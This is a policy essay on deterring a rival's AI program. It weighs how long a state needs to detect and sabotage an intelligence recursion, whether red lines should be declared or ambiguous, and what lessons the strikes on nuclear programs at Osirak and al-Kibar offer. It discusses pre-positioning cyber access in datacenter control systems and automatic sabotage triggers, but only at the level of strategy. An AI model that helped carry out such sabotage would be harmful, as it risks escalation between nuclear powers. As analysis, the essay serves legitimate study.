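A state that is sure enough to act may still act too late. Its analysts must first detect a sign that the rival has crossed the threshold and confirm that they have read it correctly. Leaders then decide whether to intervene, the armed forces or intelligence services prepare the sabotage, and the sabotage takes effect. A threshold is usable only if these five stages take less time than the rival needs to go from crossing it to gaining an irreversible advantage.

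### A sixteen-week example

Suppose a state takes four weeks to collect a warning sign, six to confirm it, and two to decide on a response. Preparing the sabotage takes three more weeks, and another week passes before it stops the rival's research. The total is 16 weeks. These numbers are illustrative, since no government has published real ones.

If a recursion gives the rival an irreversible advantage in two weeks, the watching state is still collecting its first sign at that point, and its sabotage comes 14 weeks too late. If the recursion takes six months, the sabotage comes with ten weeks to spare, enough time to repeat the six-week confirmation once. If it takes two years, the state could go through all five stages six times.

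The risk of being late also raises the probability a state needs before it acts. Under the earlier decision rule, a state could justify acting at a probability of 11% if its sabotage worked 90% of the time. If the state considers the three durations equally likely, its sabotage arrives in time in only two cases out of three. The chance of success then falls to 60%, and the required probability rises to 17%.

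Six weeks is probably optimistic for the confirming stage. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, even with the company's cooperation, and produced only a rough estimate (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A foreign agency that also needed 11 weeks to confirm would complete its sabotage in week 21, leaving five weeks to spare in the six-month case.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows a similar delay. It concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, about 16 weeks later, and "plausible" was still the strongest word METR would use. An intelligence agency would not have to wait for publication, but it would also have much worse access. (METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little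 risk of catastrophe, so the delay did no obvious harm.)

### How long a recursion might last

Abecassis, in an essay for MIRI, notes that some people think a recursion could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. The essay gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja describe the worry as being about a recursion that lasts days to weeks. They reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt".

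A state that needs 16 weeks would have enough time only if a recursion lasted longer than about four months, and the projected range of "months to years" includes both shorter and longer durations. A two-month recursion would end while analysts were still confirming the first sign. Hendrycks and Khoja could therefore be right about the projections but wrong that rivals would have plenty of time.

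In an AI Frontiers article, Arnold considers a much faster case, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the transition takes minutes, hours or days. Arnold doubts that espionage and sabotage could work in so little time. A threat to act only after a recursion begins seems unlikely to deter a state that expects the recursion to be this fast.

Several recent forecasts fall between these extremes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicted superintelligence arriving about a year after AI fully automated coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would stretch the one-year gap to about a year and a half.

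By November the forecasters were more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They thought AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They also cited a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips. On that model, less than a year would separate automated researchers from superintelligence.

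A 16-week response would be in time under most of these forecasts, though perhaps by only a few months. But nobody has observed a recursion, so forecasters have to extrapolate from research that people still direct.

### What the current pace of AI shows

METR measures AI progress partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. This is about 16 weeks, so an assessment made at the start of the example would be about one doubling out of date when the sabotage took effect. If the assessment described models that could do tasks that take a person a day, the rival's models could by then do tasks that take about two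 days.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Expert judgment can go out of date just as quickly. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts of how much AI would speed up progress. In November, they inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress at least 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their earlier forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then. An intelligence agency could easily make the same mistake about a foreign laboratory.

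There is also evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If Naam is right, a government that relied on benchmarks might think a recursion was much closer than it was.

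Even a perfectly measured doubling time would not settle how long a recursion would last, because today's trend is compatible with research keeping its present pace, speeding up or slowing down after full automation. Suppose, arbitrarily, that superintelligence lies five doublings beyond full automation. At the present pace, the recursion would take 18 months. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, it would take about seven months. If each took 20% longer than the one before, it would take about 27 months. If research went ten times faster from the start, it would take less than two months.

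Which of these is closest depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

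The second step is the most doubtful, because research requires compute for experiments as well as labor. Davidson argues that a twofold speedup without a shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. But a shortage could slow research later, and some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, which is some evidence for the faster cases.

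### Why leaders wait after a warning

The two weeks for deciding may be the least reliable figure in the example. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the major failures to foresee attacks came less from analysts missing relevant data than from the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates".

Evidence about a rival's AI program would usually be ambiguous, and leaders who did not want a confrontation could choose the harmless interpretation. They might ask for another source, then for a better one, while the rival continued its research. Each request might seem prudent, even if together they delayed the response until it was too late.

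Leaders also become used to alarms. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials received so many warnings of terrorism that they took them somewhat less seriously. In the earlier example of a rival's AI program, about 70% of alarms were false. A leader who had seen several false alarms would probably give less attention to the next alarm, even if it was correct.

Better analysis can help with this, but only to a point. Cynthia Grabo, a career American intelligence analyst, accepted that collection and organization matter, but in *Warning Intelligence* she considered how people interpret the evidence and what they do with it to be crucial. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, likewise treats warning as communication meant to prompt and enable a response. By that standard, a report telling a president that a rival's research has become 60%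 autonomous is a poor warning unless it also explains what the figure means and what the president can still do about it.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts doubted that institutional reforms could solve the problem. Governments could require analysts to assume the worst, or appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, but he concluded that such remedies either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems. Worst-case analysis seems particularly unsuitable here, since it would raise an alarm about almost any large datacenter.

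Leaders do sometimes act promptly. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* was written by the leader of a corporate intelligence team that predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to within a day. The company moved its people in response. But moving staff is cheap and easy to reverse if the prediction is wrong. Leaders deciding whether to sabotage a nuclear power's most valuable laboratories have much better reasons to hesitate, and waiting for more evidence is sometimes the right choice.

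A warning can also only partly succeed. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) places the outcomes of warning on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. A government might believe its analysts early enough to increase its spying but too late to sabotage anything, or it might recognize a recursion but badly misjudge its speed.

### Nuclear breakout time as a model

Governments already make this kind of comparison for nuclear weapons. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. Analysts estimate it by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do that work.

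Producing that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, so a plant that can do 5,000 units a year needs about a year. But if the state has a sufficient stock of uranium already enriched to 60%, only about 1% of the work remains, and the same plant could finish within a week. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges, which lengthened its estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Other governments then had a reasonable idea of how long they would have to detect a violation and respond.

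Chips are a rough counterpart to centrifuges because they limit how fast AI research can go, but AI has no counterpart to the stock of enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment, and use physics to calculate how much work is left, whereas nobody can examine a model and calculate how much research separates it from superintelligence. The rate of research is also unstable because the models that a recursion produces would do the next round of research, so an estimate of the remaining time based on the current rate would be unreliable.

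A state that has enough weapons-grade uranium still has to build a bomb, which gives its rivals extra time, but an AI developer can use a new model as soon as it is finished. Abecassis thinks stopping a rival in so little time would require a quality of monitoring and a speed of response that seem practically unattainable.

A government could still estimate a range of breakout times for a rival's AI program, and planning around the shortest estimate would be safest. With the evidence available in 2026, however, that estimate might be a few weeks, which is less time than an unprepared government would need to respond.

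### Ways to close the gap

A state can gain time to respond by choosing an earlier threshold. If a recursion might last only two weeks, a state that needs 16 weeks to respond would have to act on a development that occurred at least 14 weeks before the recursion began. Its leaders would then be weighing evidence about a recursion that might never happen, so they would probably take longer to decide and lose some of the time gained.

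An early threshold could also justify an attack on research that people still lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, although Claude had led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August. That threshold may be a sensible point for a company to take more precautions, but a rival that used it as a trigger for sabotage would already be considering an attack.

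The other remedies shorten the response itself. The table applies them to the 16-week example.

| Arrangement | Weeks until sabotage takes effect | Two-week recursion | Six-month recursion | Two-year recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 16 | 14 weeks late | 10 weeks to spare | 88 weeks to spare |
| Access prepared in advance | 13 | 11 weeks late | 13 weeks to spare | 91 weeks to spare |
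| Prepared access and a pre-authorized decision | 11 | 9 weeks late | 15 weeks to spare | 93 weeks to spare |
| Automatic sabotage after the first sign | 5 | 3 weeks late | 21 weeks to spare | 99 weeks to spare |

Preparing access means, for instance, getting into a datacenter's control systems long before there is any reason to damage them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect cyber forces to do this because preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is part of their job even in calm periods. But the rival may fix the security flaw that allowed the access or replace the equipment, so the access needs constant upkeep. A rival that discovers the access may conclude that an attack is imminent. An attacker that fears losing its access may also feel pressure to use it before the evidence is good enough.

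Leaders can also prepare their own decisions. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that American governments could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these might take and then had to improvise. A president who had already discussed what evidence would justify each kind of response might need days instead of weeks to decide. Such planning is also much less dangerous than planting malware.

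A graduated response lets a state begin with mild measures while it is still confirming the evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating interventions partly as a way to communicate growing concern. Early measures can also delay the rival. In the six-month case, suppose that a minor disruption in week 4 halves the speed of the rival's research for the next 12 weeks. When the main sabotage takes effect in week 16, the rival still has 16 weeks of work left instead of ten. But the early disruption could also alert the rival, leading it to harden its project or hurry, and could start a spiral of retaliation.

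Pre-authorization removes most of the delay in deciding, because a leader specifies in advance what officials may do without asking again once they confirm that a rival has crossed a threshold. President Eisenhower set a precedent when he gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. An attack on the United States would have been fairly obvious to those commanders, but officials watching an AI program would have to judge ambiguous evidence. The authorization might also rest on assumptions about the rival that were months out of date.

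An automatic response, which Arnold briefly mentions in AI Frontiers, would remove the confirmation as well. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system would have no one to make that judgment, and a third party that knew its trigger could set it off with planted evidence.

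In the example, automatic sabotage would still take five weeks, because the state first has to collect a warning sign and the sabotage then needs time to work. That is too slow for a two-week recursion, and for a recursion of six months or more, the slower arrangements would also be in time. Automation changes the outcome only if a recursion lasts between five and 16 weeks, or between five and 11 weeks if the state has already prepared its access and pre-authorized a decision. The state would have to accept a system that would attack on its first false alarm in exchange for an advantage in this narrow range.

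A more defensible arrangement would pre-authorize only limited, reversible measures, such as briefly interrupting a training run, and require the leader's approval for anything more destructive. The authority could expire every few weeks unless the leader renewed it, which would force someone to review the evidence again. The arrangement would deter the rival only if the rival knew about it, but the more precisely a state described the conditions for acting, the more easily the rival could stay just short of them.

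## Declared and deliberately ambiguous red lines

A state that hopes to deter its rival must decide how much of its threshold to reveal. It can announce a precise red line, describe one vaguely, explain it only to the rival's government, or keep it secret. A secret threshold may guide the state's own decisions, but it cannot deter the rival.

### What a declared line does

By declaring a red line, a state lets its rival know what to avoid. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that limits in a conflict work best when they are simple and conspicuous, because enemies have to recognize the same limit without negotiating its details. In the Second World War, for instance, the armies in Europe kept poison gas off the battlefield. A rule of "no gas" was easier to understand than one allowing "some gas", which would have raised questions about how much, where and against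 whom.

Fully automated research has some of this simplicity, since zero human researchers is a more natural stopping point than a 40% reduction. But a limit has to be obvious to both sides, and only the laboratory can easily see whether people are still involved.

A declared line also implies a promise not to attack a rival that stays below it. Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe standing still. A state that declares a line and then sabotages projects well below it gives its rival little reason to stop short of the line.

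Declaring a line in public also stakes the leader's reputation on it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two ways to make a threat believable. Leaders can sink costs, such as by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whether or not war follows, or they can tie their hands, such as by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

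The decision rule from earlier shows why. A state should act when *p* > *K*/(*sD*), where *p* is the probability of a crossing, *K* the loss from acting, *D* the harm from an unanswered crossing and *s* the chance that sabotage works. Suppose leaders also suffer a loss *A* whenever they ignore an apparent breach of a declared line. The condition becomes

*p* > (*K* − *A*) / (*sD*)

With *K* at 1, *D* at 10 and *s* at 0.9, an *A* of 0.5 lowers the threshold for attacking from 11% to 5.6%. The threat is more credible, but the state will also attack on weaker evidence.

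The effect is much smaller if the public can tell a real breach from a false alarm. If leaders suffer *A* only when the rival has crossed the line, the condition is *p* > *K*/(*sD* + *A*), and the threshold falls only to 10.5%. Public red lines are therefore safer when outsiders can check the evidence, as they could for a giant datacenter but not for a report about who designs a laboratory's experiments.

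A precise red line also lets a rival do everything just short of it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels, and Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. DeepSeek used H800s to train the base model for R1. The United States tightened the rules in 2023. A government can revise export controls fairly safely, but a state that had threatened sabotage would have to accept the workaround or move its line after the rival had complied with it.

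### The case for ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja see precise red lines as one of several ways to shape a rival's perception of risk, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing communication. They point out that laws often use terms such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly but still influence what people do. They consider tax law, which is more exact, particularly fragile. They also note that no rival seems interested in finding out how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

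An ambiguous line could restrain a rival more than a declared one would. Suppose AI development consists of numbered steps, and the rival gains 1 point from each step but would lose 30 points if sabotaged. The watching state will intervene at step 60, but the rival knows only that the line is equally likely to be at any step from 41 to 80.

At step 40, the next step carries a 1-in-40 chance of sabotage and an expected loss of 0.75, so the rival continues. At step 50, only 30 possible positions for the line remain and the expected loss is 1, so the rival has no reason to go further. It stops ten steps before the true line, whereas a declared line would have let it advance safely to step 59.

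The example depends on the rival knowing roughly where the line is. If it thought the line lay between steps 70 and 110, it would pass step 60 without expecting a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks to reduce such misunderstandings by gradually clarifying how each state would respond to specific developments. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested both official talks and "Track II" meetings (unofficial discussions between experts). If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja think an early, limited act of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

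Ambiguity also leaves both governments more room to retreat. The watching state can wait for better evidence without breaking a public promise. As for the watched state, Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American government negotiating under a Chinese threat might appear to be giving in to blackmail. This is arguably a better reason for private warnings than for vague ones, since a government can state its red line precisely in a closed meeting.

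### Objections to a line the rival cannot locate

Abecassis, in the essay for MIRI, and Wildeford and Delaney object that a rival cannot respect a red line without knowing where it is. Wildeford and Delaney ask what level of AI development would be too much for China if the United States progresses gradually towards superintelligence. They add that most people consider AI training normal and legitimate but missile strikes on datacenters unacceptable. American leaders might also mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff.

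The comparison with law does not fully answer these objections. Courts decide case by case what "reasonable" means, and their decisions guide everyone else, but rival states have no court that both would obey.

Sabotage is also an unreliable way to communicate a red line. A rival that mistakes the sabotage for an ordinary fault learns nothing about the line. For an attack to work as a message, the rival has to know who carried it out and why. The attacking state would probably have to explain this privately at the same time, and it could usually give the same explanation before doing any damage.

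Abecassis sees another problem with clarifying the line over time. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state that needs inspections to monitor its red line cannot make that threat credibly before it has them. Abecassis thinks the state might have to threaten other assets instead, which seems unprecedented, and the rival would have good reason to resist this as blackmail.

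### Netanyahu's line on Iran's uranium

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one bomb after further enrichment. Analysts generally put that amount at about 240 kilograms, and Netanyahu expected Iran to reach it by the following summer.

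Iran stayed below the line. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran had produced a total of about 190 kilograms of the material by August 2012 and 410 kilograms by November 2013. But Iran converted much of it into an oxide for reactor fuel, so the stock ready for further enrichment rose only from about 91 to 196 kilograms. Under an interim agreement with six world powers, Iran then diluted or converted the rest.

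This line's advantages were that inspectors could measure the stock in kilograms and report it to everyone, and that Iran could respect the limit without giving up enrichment. It is less clear how much the threat influenced Iran, because Iran had begun converting the material before Netanyahu's speech, and sanctions and negotiations gave it other reasons for restraint.

Iran also made progress that the red line did not cover. Between August 2012 and November 2013, it increased its installed centrifuges from about 11,000 to 19,000, which would have let it finish the remaining enrichment faster. Similarly, an AI developer that respected a limit on datacenter size could keep improving its algorithms.

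Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement, and by 2022 it had more of this uranium than Netanyahu's red line allowed. Netanyahu was out of office at the time, and Israel did not openly attack Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025.

### Obama's line on Syria's chemical weapons

President Barack Obama's line on Syria was public but imprecise. In August 2012 he told reporters that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would change his calculus. Reports of small chemical attacks followed in early 2013. In April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin. By June the White House was confident of this and promised military support for the rebels.

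On August 21, 2013, a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The American government estimated that it killed 1,429 people. Obama prepared a military strike but decided to ask Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed, and by the summer of 2014 it had handed over its declared stock of about 1,300 metric tons.

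The outcome was partly a success, since airstrikes could hardly have removed so much of the stockpile. But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces used sarin again in April 2017, and this time the United States, under President Donald Trump, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

Obama's warning to Syria about chemical weapons had disadvantages of both declared and ambiguous red lines. The phrase "a whole bunch" left Syria room to test small attacks, and because Obama gave the warning publicly, each weak response looked like a broken promise. An American president who publicly warned China against "highly automated" AI research would create the same problem, and the evidence of a violation would be much harder to judge than evidence of a nerve agent attack.

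Political scientists disagree about how much a broken promise of this kind damages a state's credibility. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in several twentieth-century crises judged threats by the opponent's current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. However, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. If Press is right, the credibility of a state's threat to sabotage AI projects depends mostly on whether the sabotage would work and how much the state fears its rival, more than on its past bluffs.

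### American ambiguity over Taiwan

The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 declares that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be of "grave concern" to the United States. It requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist such an attempt but does not commit it to doing so. This ambiguity is meant to deter China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring independence, since neither can be sure whether the United States would join a war. President Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time officials insisted that policy had not changed.

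China has not invaded Taiwan, although the difficulty of crossing the strait and the likely economic damage may explain this just as well as American policy does. That policy has been less effective against smaller steps. Since August 2022, for example, Chinese military aircraft have regularly crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, which they had mostly respected before.

US policy on Taiwan offers only limited support for an ambiguous AI threshold, because the ambiguity is mainly about how the United States would respond. A state that threatened to sabotage a rival for going "too far" in automating research would leave unclear both what would trigger a response and what the response would be, and the rival could cross the line by accident.

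China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 is closer to what Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. It authorizes "non-peaceful means" if, among other things, the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted, and leaves Beijing to judge when that has happened. Taiwan's leaders still have a fairly good idea of which actions would be most dangerous, such as formally declaring independence, because the two sides have argued about it for decades. States have no comparable history of arguing over AI.

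### What Washington and Beijing have declared about AI

Neither government appears to have publicly named an AI development that would justify sabotage or force, though either might have a secret threshold.

American policy documents focus on winning the AI race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security memorandum Trump signed in June promises "technological overmatch against every adversary". The fact sheet covers faster adoption of AI and more secure computing facilities, but doesn't specify any development in another country that would prompt an attack.

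Beijing has not publicly threatened sabotage in response to these documents, even if it saw them as the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and Khoja think states could treat as an act of war. The documents use "dominance" more loosely, to include economic competition and exports.

A recent change in US government terminology would make a declared red line harder to understand. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Until the term has a narrower meaning, an American warning against Chinese "super intelligence" could refer to anything from a chatbot to a system vastly better than humans.

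Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made some progress on communication that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the AI dialogue and channel involve no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development, but sees them as confidence-building measures that could still reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

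Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has publicly explained which incidents would require a warning through the channel or what should happen afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

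In November the leaders went further on military uses, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement limits how armies use AI, but a laboratory could automate all its research without breaching it.

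The precise limits that Washington declares concern chips. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced AI chip China could buy under license, and the Commerce Department had just tightened restrictions on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas datacenters. The United States enforces these limits by refusing sales, which is much less dangerous than sabotage.

### Chinese views

Chinese officials have mostly called for cooperation and human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for both in November, while Trump opposed global regulation. Lonergan also quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper, which warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

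Beijing would probably reject a foreign limit on its AI development, at least in public. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. That phrase presumably refers to export controls, and sabotage would be much more coercive.

Some Chinese scientists have nevertheless supported a limit that resembles the recursion threshold. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and others signed a statement with Western researchers from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. To enforce this limit, they recommended measures such as national registration of large training runs, but did not propose sabotage.

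Chinese responses to MAIM are hard to find, at least in English. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. This is plausible, but analysts who agree about the stakes may still interpret a threat differently. Abecassis recommends more research on how the two countries differ in strategic culture and risk tolerance. Such research would be especially valuable before either country relied on an ambiguous red line.

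### Which thresholds to declare

The candidate thresholds suit different degrees of precision.

| Candidate | Most suitable form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip production | Precise public line | Few companies can cross it, and both sides can count factories |
| Concentration of compute | Precise public line | Large sites are visible, and a state can stay below a set capacity |
| Large training run | Precise line, but only with inspections | Outsiders cannot count the operations, and better algorithms make the number out of date |
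| Dangerous capability | Named type of capability, with the level left vague | A published test score would show the rival which results to hide |
| Intelligence recursion | Named activity, with details discussed privately | No percentage of automation is a natural stopping point |
| Fielded AI-enabled weapon | Clear line, with the response left vague | Use of the weapon may be obvious, as an invasion of Taiwan would be |

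A state should attach only modest threats, such as sanctions or a demand for inspection, to the precise early red lines. If it threatened to bomb any datacenter above a size limit, it might soon have to choose between an unnecessary attack and an embarrassing retreat.

To deter a recursion, a government could publicly warn that it would regard AI research without human direction as a grave threat, then explain privately which signs worry it most. It could also declare what is safe, for instance by promising not to sabotage a laboratory in which people choose the main experiments and approve the training of each new model. A rival would then know how to avoid sabotage without knowing exactly what would trigger it, although it would still have to show that people were really making those decisions.

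## What the strikes on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran show

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI project for crossing a threshold, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American preemption against Iran. They wrote in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, when it was too early to judge the results. A second war has since followed. Two older Israeli strikes, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, have much longer aftermaths to examine.

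### Osirak, 1981

Iraq's plans for the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, were public, so Israel did not need spies to find it. France agreed in 1975 to supply the reactor, and Saddam Hussein, then vice president, announced that year that it was a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Governments disagreed mainly about how much plutonium it could make. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects their estimates. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and the times in the last column are based on that amount.

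| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

Iraq would also have had to escape notice. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and France could have cut off the fuel. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid on the site.

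Israel tried covert methods first. In April 1979 its agents blew up parts of Iraq's reactor at a factory in France. They may also have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program, but Iraq still got the reactor.

By the spring of 1981 the Israeli government expected the Osirak reactor to start up between July and September. Bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Prime Minister Menachem Begin treated the start-up as a deadline. Begin also faced an election on June 30 and doubted that a successor would order the attack. On June 7, eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes.

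Iraq was probably still years from a bomb when Begin ordered the strike on Osirak. He acted then because an attack would soon become much harder to carry out and justify. A state monitoring an AI project could face a similar deadline, for instance if a laboratory were about to move its work to a hardened site. It might then attack before the move, even if the research was still well short of the state's threshold for action.

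After the Osirak strike, Begin declared that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it, and said the strike would be a precedent for future governments. This policy, which became known as the Begin Doctrine, was a public red line, but it did not specify how far a nuclear program could go before Israel would attack.

### Did the Osirak strike delay Iraq?

Reiter argues that the attack on Osirak may have sped up Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. Saddam released the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret bomb program. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB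 taught Iraq how to disperse and disguise its new facilities.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that the strike had mixed effects. It triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Reiter's account differs on Saddam's earlier intentions, reporting that Saddam ordered scientists to build a bomb in December 1979.

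There is also a case that the strike on Osirak delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Jeremy Tamsett, who made what Reiter considers the best defense of the strike, argued that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it had not mastered by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. He adds that Iraq had not solved the problems of designing a bomb by 1991, so it probably would not have had a weapon by then even without the attack.

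*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, also credits the strike with a long delay, in light of later events. But the most important of those events was the Gulf War, which Israel could not have planned in 1981. In 1990 Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the raid would probably look much less successful.

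The 1981 strike on Osirak also made other governments complacent. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a program underground while creating a false sense of security. Inspectors had been able to examine the reactor that worried other governments, but after the strike they inspected its ruins and missed Iraq's larger program.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

American agencies took years to identify Syria's secret reactor at al-Kibar. According to an interview in PBS's *CIA presents new evidence of Syria N Korea nuclear link*, they first saw signs of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea in 1997. Construction began in 2001 in the desert near the Euphrates. NTI notes that the Syrians added outer walls to hide the building's resemblance to a North Korean reactor. Washington was not fully convinced that al-Kibar was the site until some time after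 2005, and it confirmed the reactor's purpose only in 2007, helped by photographs taken inside the building.

American officials had high confidence that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor and medium confidence that North Korea had helped to build it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that they had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They had not found a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, or any way for Syria to make the fuel.

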